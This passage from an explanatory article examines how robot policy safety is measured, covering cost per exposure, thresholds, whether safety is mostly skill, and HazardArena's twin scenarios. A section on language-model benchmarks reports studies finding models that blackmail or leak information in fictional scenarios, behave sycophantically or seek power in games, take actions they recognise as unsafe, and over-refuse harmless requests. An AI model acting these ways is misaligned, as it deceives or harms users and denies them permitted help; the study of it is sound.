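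Exposure time helps identify successes that depended on luck. In one episode that Lyu and colleagues examined, a robot successfully lifted a pot but spent 62 per cent of the time inside a warning or violation zone. Its arm crossed a spatial limit and stayed near something hot without breaking the heat limit. A success rate would have included none of this, and a count of violations would have left out the time spent near the hot object.

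Duration is a poor measure of an impact's severity, because it would rate a hard impact as less serious than a nudged object. Fan and colleagues found that in tabletop episodes with excessive force, the longest stretch above the force limit typically lasted one control step, or 50 milliseconds. When a robot pushed a bystander object (one that the task didn't involve) too far, the object typically stayed out of place for more than 40 steps.

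In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) also criticize summed cost, because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. They propose dividing the length of the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the episode length. In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They designed the measure for robots that are still learning, but engineers could also apply it to a finished policy.

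Researchers also use conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over only the worst runs. Suppose two robots each complete 100 runs. The first has five runs with a cost of 1, the second has one run with a cost of 5, and all other runs have zero cost. Both robots average 0.05 per run, but the worst 1 per cent of runs averages 1 for the first robot and 5 for the second. Estimating this measure takes many runs because it depends on the rarest ones.

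Severity is also hard to compare across the sim-to-real gap. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator resolves contact once per step and so smooths out brief peaks of force. A force sensor on the physical robot might register a higher peak from an identical collision, so the robot would seem to hit harder when only the measurement had changed. On their scale, a depth of 1 means twice the allowed value for both force and tilt, but it doesn't represent the same amount of harm for each.

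### Early endings and robots that barely move

Cost accumulates over time, so a robot can lower it by stopping early. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making a VLA policy safer without retraining it. One of them, RCD, chooses among the actions the policy favours by adding a bonus for the predicted safety margin of the next movements. Another, VICS-G, also accounts for whether an action is likely to leave a way to finish the task. In one simulated search for an apple, the unmodified policy failed with a cost of 23, and VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11. RCD would rank best on cost alone, at 3, but it ended the search early without reaching the apple.

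Their averages show how much difference the length of an episode can make.

| | Success | Steps | Cost per episode | Cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object search, unmodified policy | 78.0% | 92.2 | 7.97 | 8.6 |
| Object search, RCD | 67.5% | 71.2 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| Picking up objects, unmodified policy | 89.4% | 41.8 | 1.66 | 4.0 |
| Picking up objects, RCD | 77.5% | 33.7 | 0.93 | 2.8 |

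In the search task, RCD reduces cost by 88 per cent per episode and 85 per cent per step, so shorter episodes explain little of the improvement. In the pick-up task, the reduction is 44 per cent per episode but only 30 per cent per step. Dividing by steps does not account for lost successes, so Nguyen and colleagues report cost, success and episode length together. In the search task, VICS-G reduces cost by 57.5 per cent with almost no change in episode length and a loss of 2.5 percentage points in success.

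Fixing the length of episodes prevents a robot from ending them early, but not from staying inactive. Ray and colleagues tested Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot that ordinary PPO could teach to walk and complete tasks. Under a version of PPO that raises the penalty until cost meets the budget, Doggo's normalized reward was 0.0, and its excess cost was about 2 per cent of PPO's. This low cost is not evidence of caution, because a robot that couldn't move would also have a low cost. Ji and colleagues found something similar when Doggo had to reach a series of goals. Two cost-limited algorithms earned zero reward but count as compliant because their cost was also zero.

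Fan and colleagues checked their results for this problem. In most combinations of policy and task set, the robot touched something in every safe failure. In the others, it touched nothing in at most 7.2 per cent of safe failures. For the delivery robot, engineers could check how far it travelled in the 35 safe failures of case A. If it hardly left its starting point, those runs provide no evidence of how it behaves around people.

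### Dividing cost by exposure

To correct for early endings and inactivity, engineers can divide safety cost by exposure, meaning how often or how long the robot was in a position where a violation could happen. The result depends on the unit of exposure they choose.

Distance is the easiest denominator to record. Suppose a completed delivery takes 80 metres and a failed one ends after 20. The robot then covers 7,580 metres in simulation and 5,000 in case A. Violations per kilometre rise sixfold, from 0.66 to 4, while the raw count rises only fourfold. But a long empty corridor adds distance without adding danger, so moving the robot to a larger building could lower its rate. Distance also barely increases when a robot gets stuck and swings back and forth beside someone, even though this is dangerous.

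Counting violations per encounter comes closer to what the engineers want to know. If 30 of the safe failures in case A had ended before the robot reached anybody, its 20 violations would have come from 70 encounters, a rate of 29 per cent instead of 20. But the robot's behaviour also affects which encounters take place. A cautious robot may wait for a corridor to clear, so that it has only the encounters it could not avoid, and its rate per encounter may then be higher than a bolder robot's. Someone also has to decide how close a person must be to count as an encounter. The robot's own log is a bad source for counting encounters because it would leave out people the robot failed to detect.

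Dividing by time near the hazard has the opposite bias. A robot whose route includes 4 metres within 2 metres of people spends 4 seconds near them at 1 metre per second and 8 seconds at half that speed. If both speeds lead to the same number of violations per encounter, the slower robot has half as many per second. Lingering near the hazard can also lower the rate, although Lyu and colleagues treat time near danger as itself a sign of risk. It would help for engineers to report at least two of these rates together with the raw counts. If all of them rise on hardware, the choice of unit probably doesn't explain the increase.

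### Why successful runs can mislead

The unsafe share of successes seems to avoid some of these difficulties, because every completed delivery covers the whole route. But the runs a robot completes are often the easier ones, and a robot that gets worse may complete only those.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 runs in simulation and 100 on hardware, with half of each set in wide corridors and half in narrow ones. In simulation it completes every run, with violations in 1 wide run and 10 narrow ones, so 11 per cent of its successes are unsafe. On hardware it completes all 50 wide runs, 2 of them with violations, but only 10 narrow runs, 3 of them with violations. The unsafe share of successes falls to 5 in 60, or about 8 per cent, even though it rises from 2 to 4 per cent in wide corridors and from 20 to 30 per cent in narrow ones.

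Engineers can avoid this selection effect by comparing the same kinds of run in both settings and reporting failures too. Nguyen and colleagues give every method the same episodes, which makes such comparisons easier. In case B of the delivery example, selection is less of a concern because the numbers of successes and failures don't change, although the robot could still have succeeded in different runs.

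### Where the threshold lies

All of these counts depend on the chosen thresholds. Fan and colleagues rescored the same recorded runs with different limits on contact force. Across nine policies in a simulated kitchen, the average share of safe runs was 26 per cent with a limit of 100 newtons, 49 per cent with 200 and 77 per cent with 500. When they required a force to last for at least two control steps before it counted, 64 per cent of the force violations on the tabletop tasks disappeared. The policies' ranking usually changed less than the rates, but halving the force limit still changed it considerably.

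The threshold also affects how large a change appears. Suppose the robot's closest distance to each person is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, and the average drops from 80 centimetres in simulation to 68 on hardware.

| Distance that counts as a violation | Simulation | Hardware | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 centimetres | 25% | 55% | 2.2 times |
| Under 55 centimetres | 4.8% | 19% | 4 times |
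| Under 30 centimetres | 0.04% | 0.6% | 13 times |

The robot passes 12 centimetres closer on average, but a report could describe this as slightly more than a doubling or as a thirteenfold increase. Comparing the distances directly would avoid the problem, and graded costs, such as some of those in *CRAX*, reduce it.

Fan and colleagues require every threshold to come from an outside source, such as a safety standard or a hardware limit, and not from the behaviour of the policies they test. They also drop thresholds that a task makes meaningless, such as the one on tilting when a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. To compare results across the sim-to-real gap, engineers should fix the thresholds before they look at the hardware results and apply them the same way in both settings.

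### Comparing costs at equal reward

A robot that drives faster may deliver more parcels but also hit more people. Engineers can judge whether it has become less safe for the work it does by comparing its safety cost with that of another robot, or of the same robot in simulation, at the same reward. Liu and colleagues plot recorded runs with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical. The upper edge of the plotted points, called the reward frontier, shows the highest reward any run achieved at each cost.

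Testing one policy at one setting gives a single point, so engineers need several settings to draw a curve. They can train policies with different budgets, or run one policy with different speed limits. Suppose the delivery robot's simulated curve passes through 8 deliveries an hour at a cost of 0.02, 10 at 0.05 and 12 at 0.20. If the physical robot makes 12 deliveries an hour at a cost of 0.20, it is still on the simulated curve, at a less cautious point. If it makes only 10 at a cost of 0.20, it is below the curve, because its cost is four times the simulated cost for the same reward.

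Movement along the curve suggests that the robot now balances harm against progress differently, while a fall below it suggests that the robot has become less able. Liu and colleagues report a comparison that resembles the first pattern. They trained one set of policies to imitate all the recorded runs for several simulated robots, and another to imitate only the runs that stayed within the cost budget. On one group of tasks, the restriction lowered normalized reward from 57 to 48 and normalized cost from 3.35 to 0.84. The robots and their physics were the same, so the difference came from the behaviour the policies copied.

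The curve doesn't identify the cause, however. A robot that fails to detect people doesn't stop for them either, so it also saves time and commits violations, and it may land on the same bold point as a robot that has lost its caution. The result also depends on how reward is measured. In case B the robot makes as many deliveries as in simulation at four times the safety cost, which appears to put it below the curve. The delivery count doesn't include the time the robot saves by not yielding, so the same runs might lie on the curve if the reward included delivery time.

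## Whether learned caution is mostly skill

A robot that gets better at its task may also hit fewer things, and an onlooker could easily credit the second improvement to caution. A sceptic can argue against this in four steps:

1. Most of the violations that robot benchmarks record are contacts, falls or excess force.
2. Avoiding them takes accurate perception and control.
3. Policies with better perception and control therefore break fewer limits, even if they give harm no more weight.
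4. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence of caution.

Suppose the delivery robot intends to pass a glass vase with a clearance of m, but its actual path varies around the intended one with a standard deviation of s. If the variation follows a normal curve, the robot hits the vase with probability

P(contact) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x standard deviations. With m and s both at 3 centimetres, the robot hits the vase on about 16 per cent of passes. Halving the steering error s lowers this to 2.3 per cent, and so does doubling the clearance m. A wider clearance might reflect caution, whereas a smaller steering error is a gain in skill, but the contact rate depends only on the ratio between them.

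Lyu and colleagues come close to making the sceptic's argument. They suggest that safety in robots is "an intrinsic component of perception, grounding, and control competence", where grounding means connecting the words of an instruction to things in the scene. Much of the support for the argument comes from their benchmark, ForesightSafety-VLA. SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, provides some support but also the best evidence against it. All the results from these two benchmarks in this section come from simulation, and neither tests how a robot behaves around people.

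Most violations are contacts, falls or excess force partly because of what simulators can measure. Fan and colleagues score eight kinds of limit. Four concern contact force or pushed objects, two concern tilting or losing grip of a held object, and the other two concern motor torque and contact between parts of the robot's own arm. Their recordings lack the signals needed to score closeness to people, heat damage or actual spills.

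### Stronger policies that are also safer

Lyu and colleagues built 66 tabletop scenarios by adding hazards such as hot cookware to ordinary tasks, tightening safety limits, or requiring steps in a certain order. They published full scores for four policies, using five kinds of robot. For each combination of policy, task and setting, they averaged 50 episodes across three random seeds.

| Policy | Successful runs | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures | All runs with a violation |
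|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 48% | 12.5% | 28.8% | 21% |
| RDT | 40% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 36% |
| DP | 34% | 29.4% | 48.5% | 42% |
| ACT | 32% | 37.5% | 54.4% | 49% |

The policies rank in the same order in every column. The weaker ones broke limits in a larger share of both their successes and their failures, so they did not gain safety by doing less. But with only four policies, the two rankings would match exactly about one time in 24 even if success and safety were unrelated. The policies also differ in design and training, so skill may not be the only difference.

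A second experiment provides better evidence that safety depends on perception, because it changed the conditions and kept each policy the same. Lyu and colleagues tested five policies in ten of the scenarios while gradually making the layouts tighter, the camera images worse and the instructions harder to follow. Tighter layouts caused the steepest loss of safety. As the images got worse, safety cost rose before success collapsed, so a robot could still seem to work while its movements became more dangerous. Rewording an instruction made little difference, but making it ambiguous or adding malicious content raised safety cost sharply.

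Each policy's weights stayed the same throughout, so the extra violations came from changes in what the robot could perceive and in the room it had to move in. This supports the premise that avoiding violations takes perception and control, but doesn't show that they are enough. A policy trained to keep a wide margin might have had fewer extra violations when the robot's camera images deteriorated, but the experiment didn't include one.

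### Why failed runs contain more violations

Across 18,000 runs, Fan and colleagues found that 58 per cent of failed runs broke at least one limit, against 22 per cent of successful ones. Eighteen policies each attempted 200 runs on each of four sets of tabletop tasks, and four policies each attempted 900 runs of kitchen tasks. At first sight this fits the sceptic's argument well, because a policy that fails at its task also seems more likely to act unsafely.

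But task difficulty could produce the same pattern. A cramped cupboard makes it harder both to put a cup away and to avoid hitting the door, so failures and violations would occur together even if every policy had the same skill. The published averages allow a comparison of successes and failures within each set of tasks.

| Task set | Successful runs | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures |
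|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, varied positions (LIBERO-Spatial) | 96% | 13% | 86% |
| Tabletop, varied objects (LIBERO-Object) | 97% | 6% | 60% |
| Tabletop, varied goals (LIBERO-Goal) | 95% | 29% | 77% |
| Tabletop, longer tasks (LIBERO-10) | 84% | 31% | 42% |
| Kitchen (RoboCasa-365, four policies) | 45% | 46% | 58% |

Difficulty explains some of the pattern. The kitchen accounted for about two thirds of the failures but only a ninth of the successes, and nearly half of its successes were unsafe too. In the two hardest sets, failures were only 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to be unsafe than successes. The gap was much larger in the easier sets, where failures were rare. On LIBERO-Goal, for example, 192 of 3,600 runs failed, and 147 of those were unsafe.

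Tasks within a set also vary, and the one that is hardest to do safely may not be the hardest to complete. On LIBERO-Spatial, the policy OpenVLA-7B picked up a bowl next to a box of cookies in 19 of 20 attempts, but only 7 of the 20 were safe. It picked up a bowl from a stove in all 20 attempts without breaking a limit.

The violation may also have caused the failure. If a robot knocks a bowl out of reach, it can no longer put the bowl on the plate. More caution would then have made the robot more successful, so the link between failure and danger would not show that safety is just skill. In some of Lyu and colleagues' scenarios, the same movement can even be both the violation and the failure, as when a robot breaks a rule about the order of steps and fails at its task by trying to insert an object before opening the container.

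Failed runs can also last longer, because the robot may keep trying until time runs out. If every 100 steps carry a 20 per cent chance of a violation, 20 per cent of 100-step runs and 49 per cent of 300-step runs will be unsafe, even with no difference in skill or caution. For run length alone to explain the gap between 22 and 58 per cent, failures would have to last about three and a half times as long as successes. Researchers could test this explanation by counting only the violations in the first part of each run. They could also test whether violations cause failures by checking which came first, since SafeVLA-Bench records the time step of every violation.

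### When success rises and safety does not

If better policies break fewer limits, safety should improve as success rates rise. Fan and colleagues compared five policies on the same 18 kitchen tasks from the same starting positions, with 900 runs per policy.

| Policy | Successful runs | Safe runs | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% | 49% |
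| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 46% | 53% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 47% | 51% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 46% | 63% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% | 67% |

The success rate nearly doubled, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent. The strongest policy was as likely as the weakest to break a limit during a successful run. Its failures were more often unsafe, perhaps because it failed mainly on the harder tasks.

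The calculation about the vase suggests how this can happen. Accurate steering prevents contact only if the intended path is clear. Suppose the robot's usual path overlaps the vase by 1 centimetre because training never penalised brushing against it. The clearance m is then −1 centimetre, and reducing the steering error s from 3 centimetres to 1 raises the contact rate from 63 to 84 per cent. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Training rewarded the policies for accurate movements or end positions, and the success tests usually ignored how hard the robot pressed or what else it moved.

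The rankings of the policies also give only limited support to the view that learned caution is mostly skill. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across all the task sets, τ between success and safety was +0.53, but much of this arose because the kitchen tasks were harder both to complete and to do safely. Within a single task set, τ averaged +0.34, so the more successful of two policies was also the safer one in roughly two pairs out of three. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five sets. On the tabletop tasks, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2 per cent of runs and OpenVLA-7B in 69.4 per cent, but GR00T-N1.7 was safe in only 72.0 per cent of runs, against 77.4 per cent for OpenVLA-7B.

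These results are strong evidence that skill does not always make a robot safer, but they don't show that the safer policies were more cautious. None of the policies compared was trained with a safety cost, so the results mostly show how much skill alone improves safety, which was very little in the kitchen.

### Training on safe and unsafe successes

Fan and colleagues also retrained a policy with labels that marked each success as safe or unsafe. They chose π0.5, which already completed 99.5 per cent of its test runs on LIBERO-Spatial and so had almost no room to improve at the task itself. They ran it eight times from each of 200 starting positions. Of the 1,600 runs, 1,577 succeeded, and 202 of those successes broke a limit, nearly always because the robot pushed another object more than 5 millimetres. They then matched safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position to form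 607 pairs.

They trained on the pairs with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a model to favour the better item in each pair. The quantity to minimise is

log(1 + exp{β[(L(e⁺) − L₀(e⁺)) − (L(e⁻) − L₀(e⁻))]}) + λL(e⁺)

- e⁺ is the safe run in a pair and e⁻ is the unsafe one.
- L(e) is the error with which the policy in training reproduces the movements of run e, and L₀(e) is the original policy's error on the same run.
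- β sets the strength of the preference.
- λ weights an extra term that keeps the policy good at reproducing the safe run.

The two policies are identical at the start, so the expression in square brackets is zero. Training makes it negative, mainly by teaching the policy to reproduce safe runs more accurately than the original did, unsafe runs less accurately, or both. Both runs in a pair succeed, so task success can't explain why one is preferred.

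On 200 test runs from new starting positions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0 per cent to an average of 90.8 per cent over three repetitions of the training. The success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. The three repetitions reached 94.5, 89.5 and 88.5 per cent safe runs, and the smallest gain was only seven runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The policy seems to have benefited most from the contrast between a safe and an unsafe way of doing the same thing. More practice would not explain the gain. When Fan and colleagues trained the policy further by having it copy randomly chosen successes, safe or not, 84.0 per cent of its test runs were safe. When it copied only safe successes, also chosen at random, the figure was 86.0 per cent. The researchers tried each copying method only once.

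There is a good case that the training changed what the policy tends to do rather than what it can do. The most violations came from a task in which the robot lifts a bowl off a ramekin and puts it on a plate. The original policy had completed this task both safely and unsafely from 19 of the 20 starting positions used to collect training data for it. It could already do the task safely, and the training made it do so more often. This meets the condition for a failure to use an ability rather than a lack of one.

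But the policy may also have become more skilled. Some of the original safe runs may have been safe only because random variation moved the gripper clear of the ramekin. Training on those runs could have taught the robot a more accurate movement for that particular bowl. In the vase example's terms, the training may have increased the clearance m, reduced the variation s, or both.

The gain was also mostly on two of the ten tasks. These two accounted for 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes in the test, and after training their total fell to 9, 12 and 16 in the three repetitions. On the other eight tasks, the total went from 5 to 2, 4 and 6. A robot that had become generally more careful should have improved on those tasks too, although starting with only five unsafe successes left little room to show it.

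It is also unclear whether the policy was responding to predicted harm, because the labels penalised pushing a neighbouring object whether or not the push could damage anything. At most, the results support the claim that π0.5 learned to prefer leaving other objects in place. To test whether it learned anything about harm, researchers could put a fragile object and then a sturdy one in the same position and compare how much clearance the policy leaves around each.

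### Tasks that no policy completed cleanly

For each task, Fan and colleagues also found the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. On 26 of the 58 tasks that at least three policies completed, even that policy had some unsafe successes. Its unsafe share was at least 20 per cent on 15 tasks and above 50 per cent on four. One of those four was moving an item from a drawer to a kitchen counter, where every success by every policy broke a limit. The other three were turning a knob on a tabletop appliance (89.5 per cent), putting an item from the counter into a cabinet (76.7 per cent) and starting a microwave (57.1 per cent).

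These tasks make it harder to attribute a violation to a lack of skill or caution. Starting a microwave may require more force than the limit allows, in which case the benchmark should change the limit or drop it for that task. Alternatively, policies trained on similar demonstrations could all learn to hit the same drawer front. Fan and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct. A person could help to settle the question by steering the simulated arm by hand. If the person can empty the drawer without breaking a limit, the task can be done safely and the violations come from the policies.

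If there is no safe way to remove the item from the drawer, a robot can keep to the limit only by leaving it there. The benchmark would record this as a safe failure, so a cautious robot would have a lower success rate than its rivals. On such tasks a low success rate could be a sign of caution, the opposite of what the sceptic would expect.

### The same suspicion about language models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about safety tests for language models in *Safetywashing*. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most. They then measured how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings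 and −1 opposite ones.

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

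The other half of their results fit the sceptic's argument much less well. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy (−0.67), the tendency to repeat an answer the user prefers, and on MACHIAVELLI (−0.50), which scores harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without checking each benchmark. For robots, the corresponding distinction is between recognising a hazard and acting on it.

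Later studies qualify the claim further. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Tests of ethics and bias, among others, were more closely related to capability than to other tests meant to measure the same quality. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This looks like a difference in threshold, as when a delivery robot with a lower threshold for stopping stops for more people and also for more cardboard boxes. If the models had differed only in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones, those that refused more harmful requests would have refused fewer harmless ones.

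A weak model can also look safe because it tries to do harm and fails. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined AgentHarm, a test which gives models harmful tasks and the tools to carry them out. The score depends on how much of a task the model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm. On a different test, which asked models to judge records of other systems' behaviour, it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless.

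Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 with safety). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they extended the sample to 40 models, so it may not hold generally. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which systems recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Greater capability can also create the danger itself. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapons in ways that GPT-2 could not.

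None of these studies involved robots, and a chat model's refusal is very different from a robot arm's choice of path. But they show that the correlation between safety scores and capability can be positive, negative or absent, depending on what the test measures.

### Which hazards skill takes care of

The robot results vary in the same way. Skill seems to prevent a violation mainly when the hazard would also spoil the task.

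| Hazard | Change as policies improve | Does skill explain a low violation rate? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm touches itself | From 7–8% of runs for the three weakest tabletop policies to under 3% for each of the other fifteen | Mostly |
| Steps in the wrong order | Cost falls by about half from ACT to OpenVLA-oft | Mostly |
| Hot or energised objects | Cost falls by about half, but is the highest of any hazard for both policies | Partly |
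| Excess force in the kitchen | 37–43% of runs, with no clear trend as success nearly doubles | No |
| Pushing a bystander object | 7–26% of LIBERO-Spatial runs, among policies that all succeed at least 96% of the time | No |
| Tilting a carried object in the kitchen | Rises from 13% to 18% of runs between the least and most successful of five policies | No |

A robot arm usually collides with itself because it is poorly controlled, and doing steps in the wrong order tends to ruin the task. The sceptic is largely right that avoiding these hazards is a matter of skill, so a low violation rate is almost no evidence of caution.

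Heat is a less clear case. Lyu and colleagues found that ACT fell furthest behind OpenVLA-oft on heat hazards, which they take to mean that these hazards demand finer spatial reasoning. But they were comparing rates of safe success, which also depend on whether the robot finishes its task. ACT's safety cost was 2.1 to 2.4 times that of OpenVLA-oft for all five types of hazard, so skill seems to have helped about as much with heat as with the others. Heat still produced the highest safety cost for both policies. A robot can pass too close to a hot pan and still finish its task, so it doesn't need to learn to keep away in order to succeed.

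The argument fails most clearly for force and bystander objects. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 and another policy, InternVLA-M1, completed 99 and 98 per cent of their runs respectively, but π0.5 pushed a bystander object in 23.5 per cent of them and InternVLA-M1 in 7 per cent. Their success rates are too similar to explain that difference. InternVLA-M1 might move more precisely, habitually leave more room, or have learned different routes.

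The tilt limit applies only while the robot is carrying something, so a policy that seldom manages to pick up a cup has few chances to tip it. A policy that gets better at picking up cups may therefore spill more often without becoming less careful.

A person in the middle of a corridor blocks the delivery robot's way, but a person standing beside the route is more like a bystander object. If the simulated results carry over, better steering alone would do little to protect the person beside the route.

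## Tests that keep the movement the same and change the danger

A robot that never touches the glass vase beside its route may be keeping its distance because glass breaks, or its usual path may run well clear of the vase anyway. Engineers can find out which by using twin scenarios, two test scenes that require the same movement but differ in whether it is dangerous. For example, a robot arm has to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stovetop in the same place in the other.

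### What a pair of results can show

| Harmless twin | Dangerous twin | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Completes it | Completes it | The robot can do the movement and does it despite the danger |
| Completes it | Doesn't complete it | Possible caution |
| Fails | Fails | Nothing about caution |
| Fails | Completes it | Chance, or badly matched twins |

If the arm completes both the safe and the dangerous version of the task, the test rules out lost skill, but it doesn't show whether the arm has lost caution or doesn't recognise the stovetop. If the arm fails at both, its failure on the stovetop isn't evidence of caution, because an arm that drops everything will also drop the power bank before it reaches the stove.

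Most robots succeed only some of the time, so researchers have to compare rates. Let S_safe and S_unsafe be the success rates on the harmless and the dangerous twin. If the two movements are equally hard, and the robot holds back from the dangerous one in a share r of runs, then

S_unsafe = (1 − r) × S_safe

and therefore r = 1 − S_unsafe / S_safe. Here is how the calculation could work for an arm that moves from simulation to hardware.

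| | Completes harmless twin | Completes dangerous twin | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 80% | 8% | 90% |
| Hardware, if the arm is less skilled | 40% | 4% | 90% |
| Hardware, if the arm holds back less often | 80% | 32% | 60% |

With less skill, the arm completes half as many dangerous tasks as before, so it would look safer in a log of violations. If the arm can't complete the harmless twin at all, r is zero divided by zero, and the test has no result.

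### How HazardArena builds its twins

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built simulated twins for VLA policies. They took seven kinds of household hazard, including fire, electricity and privacy, from an international safety standard for personal care robots and from Google DeepMind's AutoRT project. They modelled more than 80 objects for these hazards, such as power strips, cleaning agents and pet bowls.

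Each scenario starts from a template that fixes the movement, such as picking and placing, inserting or pouring. The researchers then choose an object and a target to move it to. To make the dangerous twin, they change either the object or the target and adjust the instruction to match, but keep the layout and starting positions the same. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe twin and on a stovetop in the dangerous one. No object counts as dangerous in itself.

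The main experiment used six tasks: inserting something into an electrical outlet, dropping something into a drinking glass, putting something in a dog's bowl, pouring liquid, throwing something away and putting something in a microwave. In the dangerous versions, the object might be a metal fork, a pill, a battery or a gold ring. Each policy had up to 150 runs on the safe version of each task and up to 150 on the dangerous version.

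The researchers exclude runs that time out or fail to start. If the robot stood still until the end in some of the timed-out runs, excluding them removes some of the refusals that the test is meant to find.

### Attempt, commit and success

A robot can carry a fork to an outlet and then miss the slot by a few millimetres. A simple success rate would count this as a failure, the same as never picking up the fork. Chen and colleagues therefore record when each of three events first occurs.

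- Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the object or target that matters at that stage.
- Commit: the robot reaches a position from which the harm will follow if it carries on. For the outlet, the object must be close to the socket horizontally, and either close to it in height or touching it.
- Success: the simulator's condition for completing the task. In a dangerous twin, this is the harm itself.

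Commit counts only after an attempt, so a gripper that passes the outlet on its way elsewhere doesn't trigger it. These are the results for three policies on the outlet task, with the harmless twin first and the dangerous twin second.

| Policy | Attempt | Commit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 93%, 93% | 78%, 80% | 47%, 44% |
| NORA | 95%, 85% | 75%, 62% | 39%, 34% |
| VLA-Adapter | 78%, 71% | 54%, 48% | 38%, 37% |

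NORA committed to the hazard more often than VLA-Adapter, in 62 per cent of runs against 48, but completed it slightly less often, in 34 per cent against 37. Judged by success alone, it would therefore look slightly safer. The gap in success is only four or five runs in 150 and could easily be chance, while the gap in commitment is about 21 runs. NORA's lower rate of completed hazards seems to come from clumsiness, since in the harmless twin it finished only about half of the insertions it had committed to, while VLA-Adapter finished 70 per cent.

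Chen and colleagues conclude that NORA shows more hazardous commitment, and it does create danger more often. Judging caution, though, requires comparing each policy's commit rate with its own rate on the harmless twin. On that comparison, NORA held back in about 17 per cent of the runs in which it would otherwise have committed, and VLA-Adapter in about 11 per cent. The difference is too small to rank the two policies, but it gives no reason to call NORA less cautious.

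### Practice on harmless tasks

All the policies learned the six tasks only from 600 demonstrations of the harmless twins. Chen and colleagues tested each policy early in this training and again at the end. The policies' success rates, averaged over the six tasks, are as follows.

| Policy | Harmless twin, early | Harmless twin, final | Dangerous twin, early | Dangerous twin, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
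| π0 | 3.2% | 31.0% | 0.7% | 25.8% |
| NORA | 4.0% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 3.8% | 22.5% | 2.2% | 18.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 4.8% |

As the policies got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, even though their training included no dangerous examples. Early in training, OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the harmless or dangerous tasks, and an ordinary safety test would have given it a perfect score because it completed none of the dangerous ones.

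These policies had not lost any caution, because nothing in the 600 demonstrations taught them to hold back. The experiment does show that training on a movement doesn't also teach caution, even in models whose vision and language components contain a good deal of general knowledge about the world.

The microwave task is the main exception. π0 committed in 35 per cent of harmless runs but only 11 per cent of runs with an egg, which can burst when heated, and NORA's rate fell from 48 to 8 per cent. These drops could reflect caution or trouble gripping the egg, which has to reach the microwave before the robot counts as committed. Attempts also fell, from 79 to 48 per cent for NORA. Trouble gripping wouldn't explain that, because an attempt only requires the gripper to come close, but the policy may not have connected the word "egg" with the object. VLA-Adapter, however, committed about equally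 often in both twins (25 and 27 per cent). Repeating the test with a plastic egg of the same size and weight would help to identify the cause.

### Freezing the arm before it commits

Chen and colleagues also tested a safeguard that needs no further training. At each step it either lets the policy's action through or holds the arm still, and it intervenes mainly before the robot commits. One version follows handwritten rules about objects, such as a ban on pouring liquid over live electrical equipment. When the researchers added it to π0, it suppressed the hazards and preserved performance on the harmless twins.

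The restraint came from the rules, so π0 itself was no more cautious than before. The rules also relied on object labels from the simulator, such as "valuable", which a physical robot would have to infer from camera images. Chen and colleagues think that robust safety will probably require changing the policy itself, for example by training it to refuse. If such training lowered S_unsafe and left S_safe unchanged, lost skill could not explain the drop.

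These experiments took place in simulation. To find out whether a policy that refuses in simulation also refuses on hardware, researchers would have to run it with the same weights on the same twins in both settings.

### Surface cues

The safe and dangerous versions of a task must differ in something, usually an object and a few words of the instruction. A policy could learn to stop whenever the instruction contains the word "outlet" or the camera image shows a stovetop, and it would score well without predicting harm.

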